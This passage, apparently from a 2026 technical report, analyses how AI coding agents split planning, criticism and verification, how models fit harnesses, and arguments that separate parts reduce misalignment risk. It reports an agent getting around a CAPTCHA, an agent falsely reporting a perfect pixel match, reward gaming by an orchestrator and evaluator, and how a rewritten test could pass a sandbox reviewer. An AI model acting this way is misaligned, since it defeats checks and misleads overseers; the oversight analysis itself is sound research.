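| Factory Missions, validator | The validator's model | Yes |

Claude Code's planner is the easiest of these to replace. In 2025, Anthropic documented settings that determine which model `opusplan` uses for planning and which it uses for execution.

The advisor is a newer part that combines planning and criticism. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes how a cheaper executor can consult a stronger model, which reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or a correction. The operator can replace the advisor, but it must be a Claude model at least as capable as the executor. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, Claude decides when to consult the advisor, and no setting can force or limit the calls. Claude generally follows the advice but may depart from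 it when the evidence contradicts it. The operator therefore can't rely on the advisor as a verifier.

Operators can't always read the advice either. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer interface returns its advice encrypted, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the executor. Operators who want to read it have to choose an older advisor, such as Opus 4.8. Nushi and colleagues traced errors in their captioning system by reading what passed between its parts, so encryption removes one advantage of having separate parts.

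OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. This reviewer sees a short record of the session and the proposed action, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. If it denies the request, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row end the turn. Companies can rewrite part of the reviewer's policy.

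OpenAI's sample configuration lets operators choose a separate model for ordinary code review and define a reviewer with its own settings file. For planning, it lists only a separate setting for reasoning effort, so the same model still plans and acts.

Rubber Duck, the critic in Copilot's command-line agent, deliberately uses a model from a different company than the main model. As of May 2026, Copilot paired GPT sessions with a Claude critic and Claude sessions with GPT-5.5 (GitHub, 2026). Users get some protection against shared errors without configuring anything, but Copilot chooses the critic for them.

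Factory's Missions is the closest arrangement to Rajasekaran's. A planner divides up the work, workers write the code, and validators decide whether it is correct. Workers can't make the final judgement on their own code and validators can't repair it, so a fault goes back to the planner as new work. An operator can set the worker and validator models separately in a single command.

Developers now also promote separate planners as a way to save money. The Decoder reported Anthropic's figures for combining Fable 5, then its most capable widely available model, with the cheaper Sonnet 5. When Sonnet did the work and Fable advised it about once per task, the pair reached about 92% of Fable's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. When Fable planned and several Sonnet agents searched, they reached 96% of Fable's score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

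By these figures, using the separate planner gives slightly worse results than using Fable for everything, but costs much less. An operator should therefore compare the cheap model alone, the cheap model with the planner, and the strong model alone. They would need to repeat the comparison when either model changes because, according to Anthropic's documentation, the advisor helps less as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

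### Dropping a part and losing the option

Rajasekaran removed the sprints because they no longer seemed worth having, but could restore them by changing the harness. The billing company can likewise restore a planner it drops after a model upgrade. The old configuration may not be enough, since a part that needed several rounds of tuning for one model will probably need more tuning for the next.

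The company has less choice about planning that the developer has trained into the model. It can put another planner in front of the model, but the model will still plan as it works and may depart from any plan the harness doesn't enforce, as in Oota and colleagues' experiment. Even a harness that gives the model one step at a time restricts the model's own planning but doesn't replace it.

A verifier is easier to add because it can check the finished result. The company can still add one no matter how much checking the model has learned to do itself.

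Some limits come from the product rather than the model's weights, so a developer could lift them without retraining. An operator that uses Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock can't add the advisor, because Anthropic offers it only through its own interface. Anthropic's newest models also reject requests that force them to call a particular tool, so an operator can prompt the model to consult the advisor but can't require it to.

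### Should task scores decide whether a safety verifier stays?

Rajasekaran judged the evaluator by whether it improved the finished application enough to justify its cost. This test is sensible for a part meant to improve quality, but it can give the wrong answer for a verifier meant to prevent rare but serious harm.

Suppose two in every thousand of the billing agent's repairs would send wrong refunds to many customers. A verifier catches half of them, and the agent then repairs them correctly. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the sound repairs. Zhang and Chang's formula gives the change in the success rate as

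0.002 × 0.5 − 0.998 × 0.01 ≈ −0.009

The verifier lowers the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, so a company that looked only at this score would remove it. Now suppose that each bad repair costs $50,000 and each wrongly blocked one costs $200 of an engineer's time. The average benefit per repair is then

0.002 × 0.5 × $50,000 − 0.998 × 0.01 × $200 ≈ $48

If the verifier costs less than $48 per repair to run, the company should keep it.

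Ordinary benchmarks may not include the rare failures that a verifier could catch. If an agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 200 tasks has only about a 2% chance of including such an attempt, so even a good verifier would almost certainly appear useless.

OpenAI evaluated Auto-review's usability by checking how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had approved. To evaluate safety, OpenAI used artificially modified data, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. OpenAI reports that when Auto-review denied a request in internal deployment, Codex found an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases, so a safety verifier need not stop much useful work.

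A verifier kept for safety still needs to be tested. Neither its acceptance rate nor the share of dangerous actions it catches is enough alone, because a verifier could do very well on the first by approving everything or on the second by denying everything. The billing company could plant faults in copies of real repairs, such as a rewritten refund test or a command that sends customer records to an outside address, and count how many the verifier stops. It would also have to count how many sound repairs the verifier blocks. If the company relied on Auto-review alone, the rewritten test would probably get through, because the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and Auto-review examines only actions that need permission to leave it.

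## Can the model and the harness still be changed independently?

When one model plans, acts and checks its own work, the main parts an operator can still replace are the whole model and the whole harness. Connecting a new pair is usually easy, because the two communicate through a provider's programming interface and a small program can translate between providers' formats. It's harder to predict whether the new pair will work as well as the old one.

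### The same models in different harnesses

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports 6,204 scored runs across 66 configurations. The runs cover five models in each of four harnesses on three sets of tasks, plus OpenAI's Codex with GPT and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude. The table shows the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each model-harness pair solved.

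| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

Claude solved five more tasks than GPT in OpenHands (7.94 points) and 19 fewer in Pi (30.16 points). A company that chose Claude for its OpenHands result and then moved to Pi would have a model that solves half as many tasks there as GPT. Only one run counted per task, so chance could explain Claude's small lead in OpenHands, but it is a much less likely explanation for GPT's lead in Pi.

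Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, give a formula for how well a particular model and harness fit each other:

I = Q_mh − Q_m − Q_h + Q

Q_mh is the score of the pair, Q_m is the model's average over all harnesses, Q_h is the harness's average over all models, and Q is the overall average. The term I would be zero if a harness added the same number of points to every model. When only Claude and GPT in OpenHands and Pi are included, the averages predict 47.6% for Claude in OpenHands. It scored 57.1%, so I is +9.5 for that pair, and it is −9.5 for Claude in Pi. The parts' contributions clearly don't add up here, as the option calculation for the billing company assumed they would.

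A model doesn't always do best in its own developer's harness. Claude did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, but Claude Code was its best harness on the other two sets of tasks, which cover general terminal use and professional work. Codex wasn't GPT's best harness on any of the three sets. DeepSeek's own harness gave its model the highest score on Terminal-Bench, by a single task, and the lowest on both other sets. The best harness changed from one set to another for every model except Kimi, which always did best in openJiuwen.

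Costs also depended on the combination of model and harness. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

### How a harness reports failure

To find out why the fit varied, Li and colleagues read records of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. In ten pairs of runs, they found 192 points where something had failed and the model could have responded. In 180 of them, the model started its response without prompting from the harness. Whether the harness had reported the failure in a form the model could use often mattered more.

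OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi finished its design and sent the same incomplete command four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi wrote any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

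Pi has a different weakness. Its shell sets no default time limit on commands. In one task, Kimi ran a script for the image editor GIMP that lacked a command to quit the program. In Pi, the script hung until the task's 40-minute deadline, and Kimi got no signal that anything was wrong. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped a similar command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the cause, found that GIMP had already saved the image, and passed. GPT set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, so it depended less on the harness to stop commands that hung.

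An operator can fix some of these mismatches with a few lines of code, for example by setting a default time limit. Li and colleagues didn't test such fixes, though, and their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one component. Most of their detailed cases involve Kimi, so they explain little of Claude's 27-point drop between OpenHands and Pi.

Fixing other failures probably requires a better model. openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. Kimi received this prompt on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the prompt didn't decide the result in any pair the researchers read. In one task, Kimi had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. When prompted to recheck, it spent seven more turns using the same faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

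A harness can also change what an agent will do. In one task, GPT reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and in three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of these harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue working. After the second such message, GPT installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and completed the task. An operator choosing among these harnesses by their scores on this task would have preferred openJiuwen, where the agent got around the check.

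### Which models are most sensitive?

Yao and colleagues first posted Harness-Bench in May 2026. A later version compares how seven harnesses perform with ten models on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a repository. A program checks separate parts of the finished work and gives partial credit.

For nine of the ten models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with public weights, it varied by 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. The gap was this large partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used Goose's shell to read the files.

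Models with higher average scores generally varied less across harnesses (ρ = −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen), but this pattern isn't a safe rule for choosing a harness. On Terminal-Bench in the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest average of the five models and the widest range. Counting only tasks completed in full, Yao and colleagues also found that strong models remained sensitive to the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its rate of full completion ranged from 23.0% in Claude Code to 32.1% in Hermes.

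The researchers then used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model and tested those choices on the rest. Full completion was about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with one harness for all models, but the average score changed by no more than 0.14 points. So if partly finished work is useful, an operator could change models and keep a good harness without losing much on average. The billing company has more reason to reconsider the harness when it changes models if it needs every part of a repair to be right.

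Both studies suggest that operators can exchange models and harnesses. Most pairs worked without special tuning, and harnesses from outside companies sometimes beat the model developer's own. But how much an exchange changed the results depended on the model, the task and the measure of success, so an operator has to test the new pair on its own work. This may take more tasks than expected, because chance alone can make equally good pairs score differently. If both solve about half of their tasks on average, the gap is typically about nine percentage points with 63 tasks and about five with 200.

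### Training a model inside a harness

A developer can improve the fit between model and harness by training the model in the harness it will use, and recent systems make this possible without rewriting the harness. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a small program between the two to pass on each request and record exactly what the model wrote. After each run, a test suite scored the repair, and GRPO updated the model's weights. The training skipped text that the harness had written, just as Chain-of-Agents skipped search results. *LEGO-RL* (2026) takes the same approach and also excludes subagents' text from the training data.

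Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B in each of four harnesses, then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness where it had trained.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

They attribute the model's large gain in Codex to learning that harness's unfamiliar tool formats and way of submitting repairs. The model already did well in Qwen Code, which is from the same developer, so it had less to learn there. Even after training, it did worse in Codex than it had before training in any of the other three harnesses. Switching from Codex to any of them would therefore have improved results more than training did, and an operator who could not retrain the model could still have switched.

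We can't tell from the experiment whether a model trained in Codex gets worse in other harnesses, because nobody tested the copies in each other's harnesses. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, where they trained small models on simulated household tasks in three versions of a harness. The minimal version described each tool in one line. The middle version also listed the tools that could be used at each step, and the richest added full descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying.

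In one experiment, the tools were given a new format after training but still let an agent do the same things. To go to a drawer, for example, an agent that had originally called a tool named "Go" now had to call "ReceptacleControl" and specify "navigate_to" as the action. Training with GRPO in the minimal harness made a seven-billion-parameter model worse at using these unfamiliar tools. It succeeded in only 2.7% of tasks with the new format, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any training.

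With another training method, the model trained in the minimal harness got the format wrong in 81.2% of its calls, often by inventing plausible tool names such as "GoTo". The model trained in the richest harness got the format right in 95.7% of its calls, although its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. How much a model depends on the harness it was trained in therefore varies, and a developer can reduce that dependence by giving the model better information about its tools during training.

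Adding a better harness after training helped less than training with it from the start. For the seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the gap was 20.7 points with the middle version of the harness and 22.5 with the richest. For a smaller model, brief extra training in the richest harness closed more than half the gap.

These were small models, and the better harnesses used information from the simulator that might not be available in a real deployment. For frontier models the evidence is mixed. In the study by Li and colleagues, Codex was not GPT's best harness, as we would expect it to be if training had tied GPT tightly to its developer's own harness. However, in February 2026 Google released a separate version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that was better at prioritising an operator's own tools when a shell was also available. This suggests that the ordinary version tended to use the shell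 instead, and that prompts couldn't fully correct this. Guo and colleagues expect models and harnesses to develop together, with records of real runs used to update both.

### When the developer changes or retires the model

An operator can keep a harness as long as it likes but can use a model only while someone offers it. The main providers' policies in late 2026 differ in how much warning they give before withdrawing a model and in what happens afterwards.

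| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests for a retired model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones such as Codex models | Fail |
| Google | Two weeks for preview models | Sometimes go to a newer model |

OpenAI's previews can also disappear after about two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to retire any model faster for safety or compliance reasons.

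An operator can usually request a fixed version of a model until that version is retired. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will not change. The software that serves the model, including its safety classifiers, can still change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

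On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. After this automatic switch, the billing agent would keep running under the old model name, and the company might not notice that the error rates it had measured no longer applied. If the requests failed instead, the agent would stop, which would be inconvenient but easy to notice.

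If a single model plans, criticises and verifies, replacing it changes all three functions at once. Suppose the billing company's old model made a faulty plan in 20% of repairs and caught 80% of those faults, so 4% of repairs failed. The new model makes faulty plans in only 10% of repairs but catches half of them, so 5% fail. Combining the new planning with the old checking would reduce failures to 2% if the old model caught the same share of the new faults, but the company can't do this inside one model. Once the old model is no longer available, the company can't go back to it either. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o to restore when it withdrew its flattering update.

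Model retirement also affects systems with separate modules. All four models in VeriMAP's comparison of planners have been retired or soon will be. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as retired in June 2026. OpenAI will shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and the executor, GPT-4o mini, on January 14, 2027. After that, about a year after the comparison was published, nobody will be able to repeat it through the two companies' standard interfaces. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to offer them again, but has given no date.

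Operators that have fine-tuned a planner or verifier lose it when they lose access to its base model. OpenAI customers will also lose the usual way to make a replacement, because the company will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027.

When operators buy the harness and model as one service, both can change together. In September 2026, Google replaced one version of Antigravity, an agent it hosts for operators, with another whose built-in tools had new names and formats. Operators that ran those tools on their own computers had 18 days to adapt their code before the old version shut down.

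The billing company can reduce these problems by using a verifier from a different developer, since two developers are unlikely to retire their models on the same day. It can then keep the verifier fixed while it tests a new planner, and later do the reverse. It could also run a model with public weights on its own hardware, where no provider can retire it. Either way, it should test the replacement on its own repairs while the old model is still available, because afterwards it will have only old records to compare against.

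## Can agent functions be trained and still be kept separate?

A developer can train an agent on the agent's own runs without putting every function into one set of weights, either by training a single part or by giving each role its own weights. Which parts an operator can replace afterwards depends on which ones the developer trained and how far the parts have adapted to each other.

### One trained part among frozen ones

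*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, an agent with four modules. On each turn, the planner sets a subgoal and picks a tool, the executor calls the tool, and the verifier checks whether the agent has enough information to answer. If not, the loop continues with the new result added to a shared record. Otherwise, the generator writes the answer. All four modules started as the same seven-billion-parameter model, and training changed only the planner's weights.

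The researchers ran the whole loop eight times per question. They gave every planning decision in a run the same reward, 1 if GPT-4o judged the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. They then compared four planners on six tests of search, general assistance and mathematics, with the other modules unchanged.

| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original small model | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o, not trained in the loop | 44.3% |
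| Small model, trained to imitate GPT-4o's planning | 19.5% |
| Small model, trained inside the loop | 55.7% |

Training the small planner with its partners helped about three times as much as replacing it with a far larger model. GPT-4o also graded the answers, so part of the gain could come from a better fit to its grading, though most of these questions have short answers, which limits this effect.

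An operator can still replace the trained planner but will have trouble finding a better one. Switching to GPT-4o would have gained six points before training but would lose eleven after it. A new planner probably needs the same training to perform as well.

The tools were easier to replace. After training, the researchers upgraded two tools from the small model to GPT-4o without retraining the planner. The score rose by 13 points on questions that combine facts from several articles, 6 on competition mathematics and 1 on GAIA. They didn't upgrade the verifier, so this test provides little evidence about replacing it.

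*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on one of its models, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. An orchestrator, a planner that also creates and directs subagents, divides a task among up to 100 of them working in parallel. The subagents ran on frozen earlier versions of the model. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and treated the subagents' answers as observations, much as Chain-of-Agents treated search results. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to training a football team's coach but not its players.

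Moonshot froze the subagents because training everything together made it unclear which part deserved credit and made the training unstable.

Even with frozen subagents, the outcome reward wasn't enough. The orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. An orchestrator could earn that reward by creating pointless ones, so Moonshot added another for subtasks that the subagents completed:

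r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the task result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only r_perf counts.

Moonshot measured time in critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage takes 21 critical steps, although the agents did 34 steps in total. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents would reduce the count to 11, but adding a fourth short job would not reduce it.

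The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent, and reached a given score on a test of broad web searches 3 to 4.5 times faster. But a single agent using a simpler method, discarding its old context when it ran out of room, scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. These comparisons also don't show whether freezing the subagents reduced performance, because none of them included a jointly trained team.

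During training, Moonshot started with small subagents and later moved to larger ones, which suggests that the orchestrator doesn't depend on one particular subagent model. K2.5's weights are public, so an operator with its own harness could try other models as subagents, but the published results cover only subagents based on K2.5. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other industrial system in its sample whose developer had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

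*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reviews the reverse arrangement, in which the main model stays frozen and developers train subagents to serve it. For example, a search subagent earns a reward when the main model answers correctly using the documents the subagent found. This design is the most accessible to an operator. The billing company can't retrain Claude, but it could train a small model to find all the code that calls a function, and reward it when Claude's repair passes the test suite. The company would have to pay for Claude's attempts during training. It could later replace the small model freely, but if it replaced Claude, the small model might no longer find what the new main model needs.

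### Separate weights for each role

Training all the roles makes them harder to keep separate, because each role learns from what the others do. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training small models on mathematics and code in several workflows. In one, all roles shared an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, and in the other, each role had its own. Every role received the same outcome reward.

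Separate adapters learned faster than a shared one and usually reached a higher peak. In a workflow where three copies of a model answer a question and another role decides the final answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 50.9% on mathematics with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one.

Part of the apparent benefit of separation came from tuning, so this gap isn't good evidence that solving and judging conflict inside shared weights. Training counted a short verdict as much as a long solution, so the judging role dominated the updates. After a correction for length, the shared adapter learned almost as fast and reached about the same peak.

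The largest gain came from a loop in which a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back. With separate adapters, the 1.7-billion-parameter version's score on mathematics rose from 28.7% to 57.6%. The same model trained alone and answering once scored 49.9%.

The evaluator had mostly learned to recognise whether an attempt was finished, and had barely learned to recognise whether it was correct. The length limit cut off many attempts. In one set of results, the evaluator sent back 683 of the 756 wrong attempts that had been cut off, but only 2 of the 99 wrong attempts that were complete. Although the generator and evaluator had separate weights, they had learned a joint strategy, in which the generator finished its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be correct and completed the others on the next turn.

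An operator could replace this evaluator with one line of code that sends back every unfinished attempt. Zeng and colleagues found that such a rule worked about as well at the two larger model sizes. Removing the evaluator without replacing it would do more damage, because the generator's first attempts were worse than the answers of a model trained alone. Reusing the evaluator elsewhere would also be a mistake, because if it checked billing repairs, for example, it might approve almost any edit that looked complete.

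These were small models without tools, and the researchers ran each setting once. But an evaluator that receives only the team's reward will learn whatever helps the team, which may not be how to evaluate.

A developer can give the evaluator its own reward. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, where the roles share most of their weights, the judge earns 1 point for approving a specification that a conventional planning program can solve and loses 1 for approving one the program can't solve. Rejections earn or lose half a point. The role that writes the specification receives a point if the program solves it, plus a bonus for a high score from the judge.

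The roles would remain coupled even if they shared no weights. Suppose half of the specifications are solvable. A judge that approves everything averages 0, and a perfect judge averages 0.75. Once the writer has improved and 90% are solvable, the same two judges average 0.80 and 0.95, so the advantage of judging perfectly falls from 0.75 to 0.15. The bonus also gives the writer an incentive to learn what the judge tends to approve, including what it approves by mistake. The planning program limits this, because neither role can influence its verdict.

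Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, identified another coupling, which arises in how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose 90% of the billing agent's runs succeed, but the critic works mainly on difficult repairs, of which only 30% succeed. Measured against the average of all runs, each failure gives the critic an advantage of −3 and each success only +0.33. Training then mostly discourages whatever the critic writes, in large and unstable steps, although it may be doing well with hard cases. Feng and colleagues instead compare each role with its own average:

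A = (R − μ_k)/σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the steps where role k was active. The critic's advantages become +1.53 for a success and −0.65 for a failure. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average scores by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search.

*TeamTR* (2026) tested the effect of replacing one model in a jointly trained team of three, which had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After 20 stages of training, the researchers replaced the smallest with a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18%, even though the new model was much larger, and recovered only gradually with further training. Aligning the new model on 500 sample inputs before it joined the team largely prevented the drop, but an operator can do this only if they can train the new model.

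Smaller changes can cause less trouble. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) paired searchers and answer-writers from different points in their joint training. Later answer-writers made better use of the same evidence, whichever searcher had found it. Later searchers did at least as well as earlier ones on a fixed set of questions. An operator could therefore upgrade either role, at least to a later version from the same training run.

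### Training parts for partners they have not met

If parts adapt to each other when they train together, a developer might train them separately. *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules* (Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera, 2021) tried this with a network that answers questions about pictures. One module finds the object that the question is about, and others describe or count what it finds.

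The finding module was hard to train because nobody had data showing its correct output, only the final answers. The researchers attached a small temporary module that predicted the answer from the marked regions, trained the finding module through it, and then discarded it. They trained the remaining modules on the finding module's stored output.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained end to end | 54.87% |
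| Modules trained separately | 54.49% |
| Modules trained separately, with redesigned interfaces | 56.66% |

Training the modules separately lowered performance by less than half a point. In the redesigned version, the finder had to return a number between 0 and 1 for each region instead of an unbounded score, so that its output had a fixed meaning for any module that used it. That version also had other architectural changes and a wider search for good training settings, so the two-point gain can't be attributed to the interfaces alone. The later modules weren't fully independent, because they had learned from one particular finder.

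*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) surveys many designs of this kind and gives an example in which the parts had never been trained together. Developers lacked the data to train a model to parse grammar in Guaraní, a South American language, so they trained one module on the language and another on parsing in other languages, then combined the two. Modules like these can be changed without affecting the rest of the network, but they work inside one model, so usually only the developer can replace them.

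Parts built from language models can communicate in ordinary language, which they don't have to learn from each other. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older game-playing agents did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves, probably because they had developed private conventions in training. The researchers call the mixed-team result preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models.

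Further joint training could bring private conventions back. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tries to prevent this by training each agent to be cautious about what its partner might do. When agents of different sizes that had not trained together debated school mathematics, this raised the share of debates that ended with both correct by up to 19%, compared with a standard method. With a planner trained this way, the billing company could change the executor and lose less of what the planner had learned.

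### What separation costs

The published comparisons don't show a consistent loss of accuracy from keeping the functions separate. Before any training, AgentFlow averaged 47.2% on four search tests, compared with 33.3% for Search-R1, a single model of the same size trained to search. On mathematics, the untrained modules scored 31.7%, below the 37.0% of a trained single model, but they reached 51.5% once the planner had been trained. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, however, letting a single model write a longer answer closed most of the gap to the best workflow at the two larger model sizes.

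Delay is a more predictable drawback. AgentFlow averaged 5.4 turns on GAIA when allowed ten. Each turn uses a planner, an executor and a verifier, and a generator runs at the end, so the average task takes about 17 module calls in sequence. Moonshot's swarm shortens the wait by running subagents in parallel, but the operator still pays for every subagent's work.

A fixed interface can also discard information, as when the billing executor receives only the title of each step. A developer can add a field for missing information, such as the planner's uncertainty, but only after noticing that it is missing. A jointly trained model can learn what to pass from one stage to the next.

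### The same choice in self-driving cars

Carmakers have argued about this for longer than developers of language-model agents have. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers in early 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with one network trained end to end on video.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended this choice in 2025 by arguing that nobody can define a good interface between perceiving the road and planning a path. He contrasted chickens crossing a road with geese that intend to keep standing on it. A car should wait for the chickens and drive around the geese, but both might look much the same in a list of objects with positions and speeds.

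Waymo's December 2025 account of its driving system suggests that a developer can combine joint training with separate checking. The parts of the driving model train together and pass each other learned signals. The model also produces a structured description of the objects and the road, and a separate layer in the car checks the path it proposes. The description is used for checking and simulation, so it doesn't have to contain everything the planner needs.

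Mobileye, which sells driving systems to carmakers, has argued that a network trained on human driving may learn behaviour that is common but wrong, such as rolling through a stop sign. In 2017 it proposed explicit safety rules that can constrain any planner. One gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 56.5 metres. An engineer can change ρ, a, b and B without retraining the planner.

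These companies are arguing for what they sell. Their safety records can't show which of them is right, because the cars also differ in their sensors, maps and the places where they drive.

Mobileye's rule works with any planner, learned or not, but it needs measurements of the distance and both speeds. If the planner and the check rely on the same perception and it misses the car ahead, both will fail. Separate checking is easier with the billing company's test suite, because it can run the edited code itself and doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it changed.

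## What does the loss mean for the risk from misaligned agents?

An agent is misaligned if it doesn't reliably do what people intend, for example because it ignores the limits they set. A misaligned agent can still get excellent test scores. In 2023, Eric Drexler and Seth Herd each argued that agents built from separate parts would pose less risk of misalignment. Both arguments depend on keeping the part that judges a plan separate from the part that wrote it.

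### Drexler's open agencies

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a unitary agent, a single system with its own goals that plans in private and then acts. He proposed an "open agency", in which people supply the goal as a prompt and several generative models propose plans. Other models help people compare the plans, and other agents each carry out a small task within a schedule and a budget. Separate monitors check the results and guide changes to the plan.

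Drexler assumes that planners write plans in a form other parts can carry out, which also makes the plans at least partly readable to people. He also assumes that the critics are diverse and independent, and that the agents act in small steps, so someone can intervene between them. If all this holds, no single model has to be perfectly aligned, because a bad plan has to get past critics that don't share the planner's flaw. In a later discussion, Drexler argued that deliberately making AI systems diverse can almost guarantee that they won't cooperate against people.

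Drexler concedes that unitary agents may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks, such as driving a car, and that his proposal may need more coordination between people than they can easily achieve. Most importantly here, he concedes that an open agency consists of roles, and that one very capable model could fill all of them. A developer could therefore follow his diagram with a single set of weights, but the critics would then hardly be independent, since even judge models from different companies share many errors.

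A commenter on *The open agency model* further objected that choosing among finished plans gives people little control. Choosing one of N plans provides at most log₂ N bits of information about what they want. Even a choice among four billion plans would provide only about 32 bits, while a serious plan contains thousands. If the billing company chooses from eight plans, its choice provides at most three bits, and the planner determines nearly everything else. The commenter suggested giving feedback on successive versions instead, which is an argument for having a critic as well as a verifier.

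Another reader pointed out that developers can also give a single-model agent a budget, a time limit and a person who approves its actions. Operators do this in 2026, so merging the planner and critic doesn't remove these protections.

### Herd's independent review

Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023) describes a way to review the plans of agents like AutoGPT, an early program that prompted a language model repeatedly until it reached a goal. Before the agent acts, the harness prompts a fresh instance of a model to identify how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. More instances then estimate how likely that side effect is, and the harness averages their answers. If the average is too high, the harness requests a new plan or consults a person.

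Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a billing plan will harm customers at 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 60%. The average is 16%, so a limit of 10% would stop the plan, although four of the five reviewers saw little danger.

A fresh instance hasn't read the discussion that produced the plan, so only the plan's text can mislead it. Herd also recommended using several kinds of model, which makes collusion harder. He expected developers to adopt the review because they would want to check whether plans work anyway, and adding a few safety questions would take little extra work.

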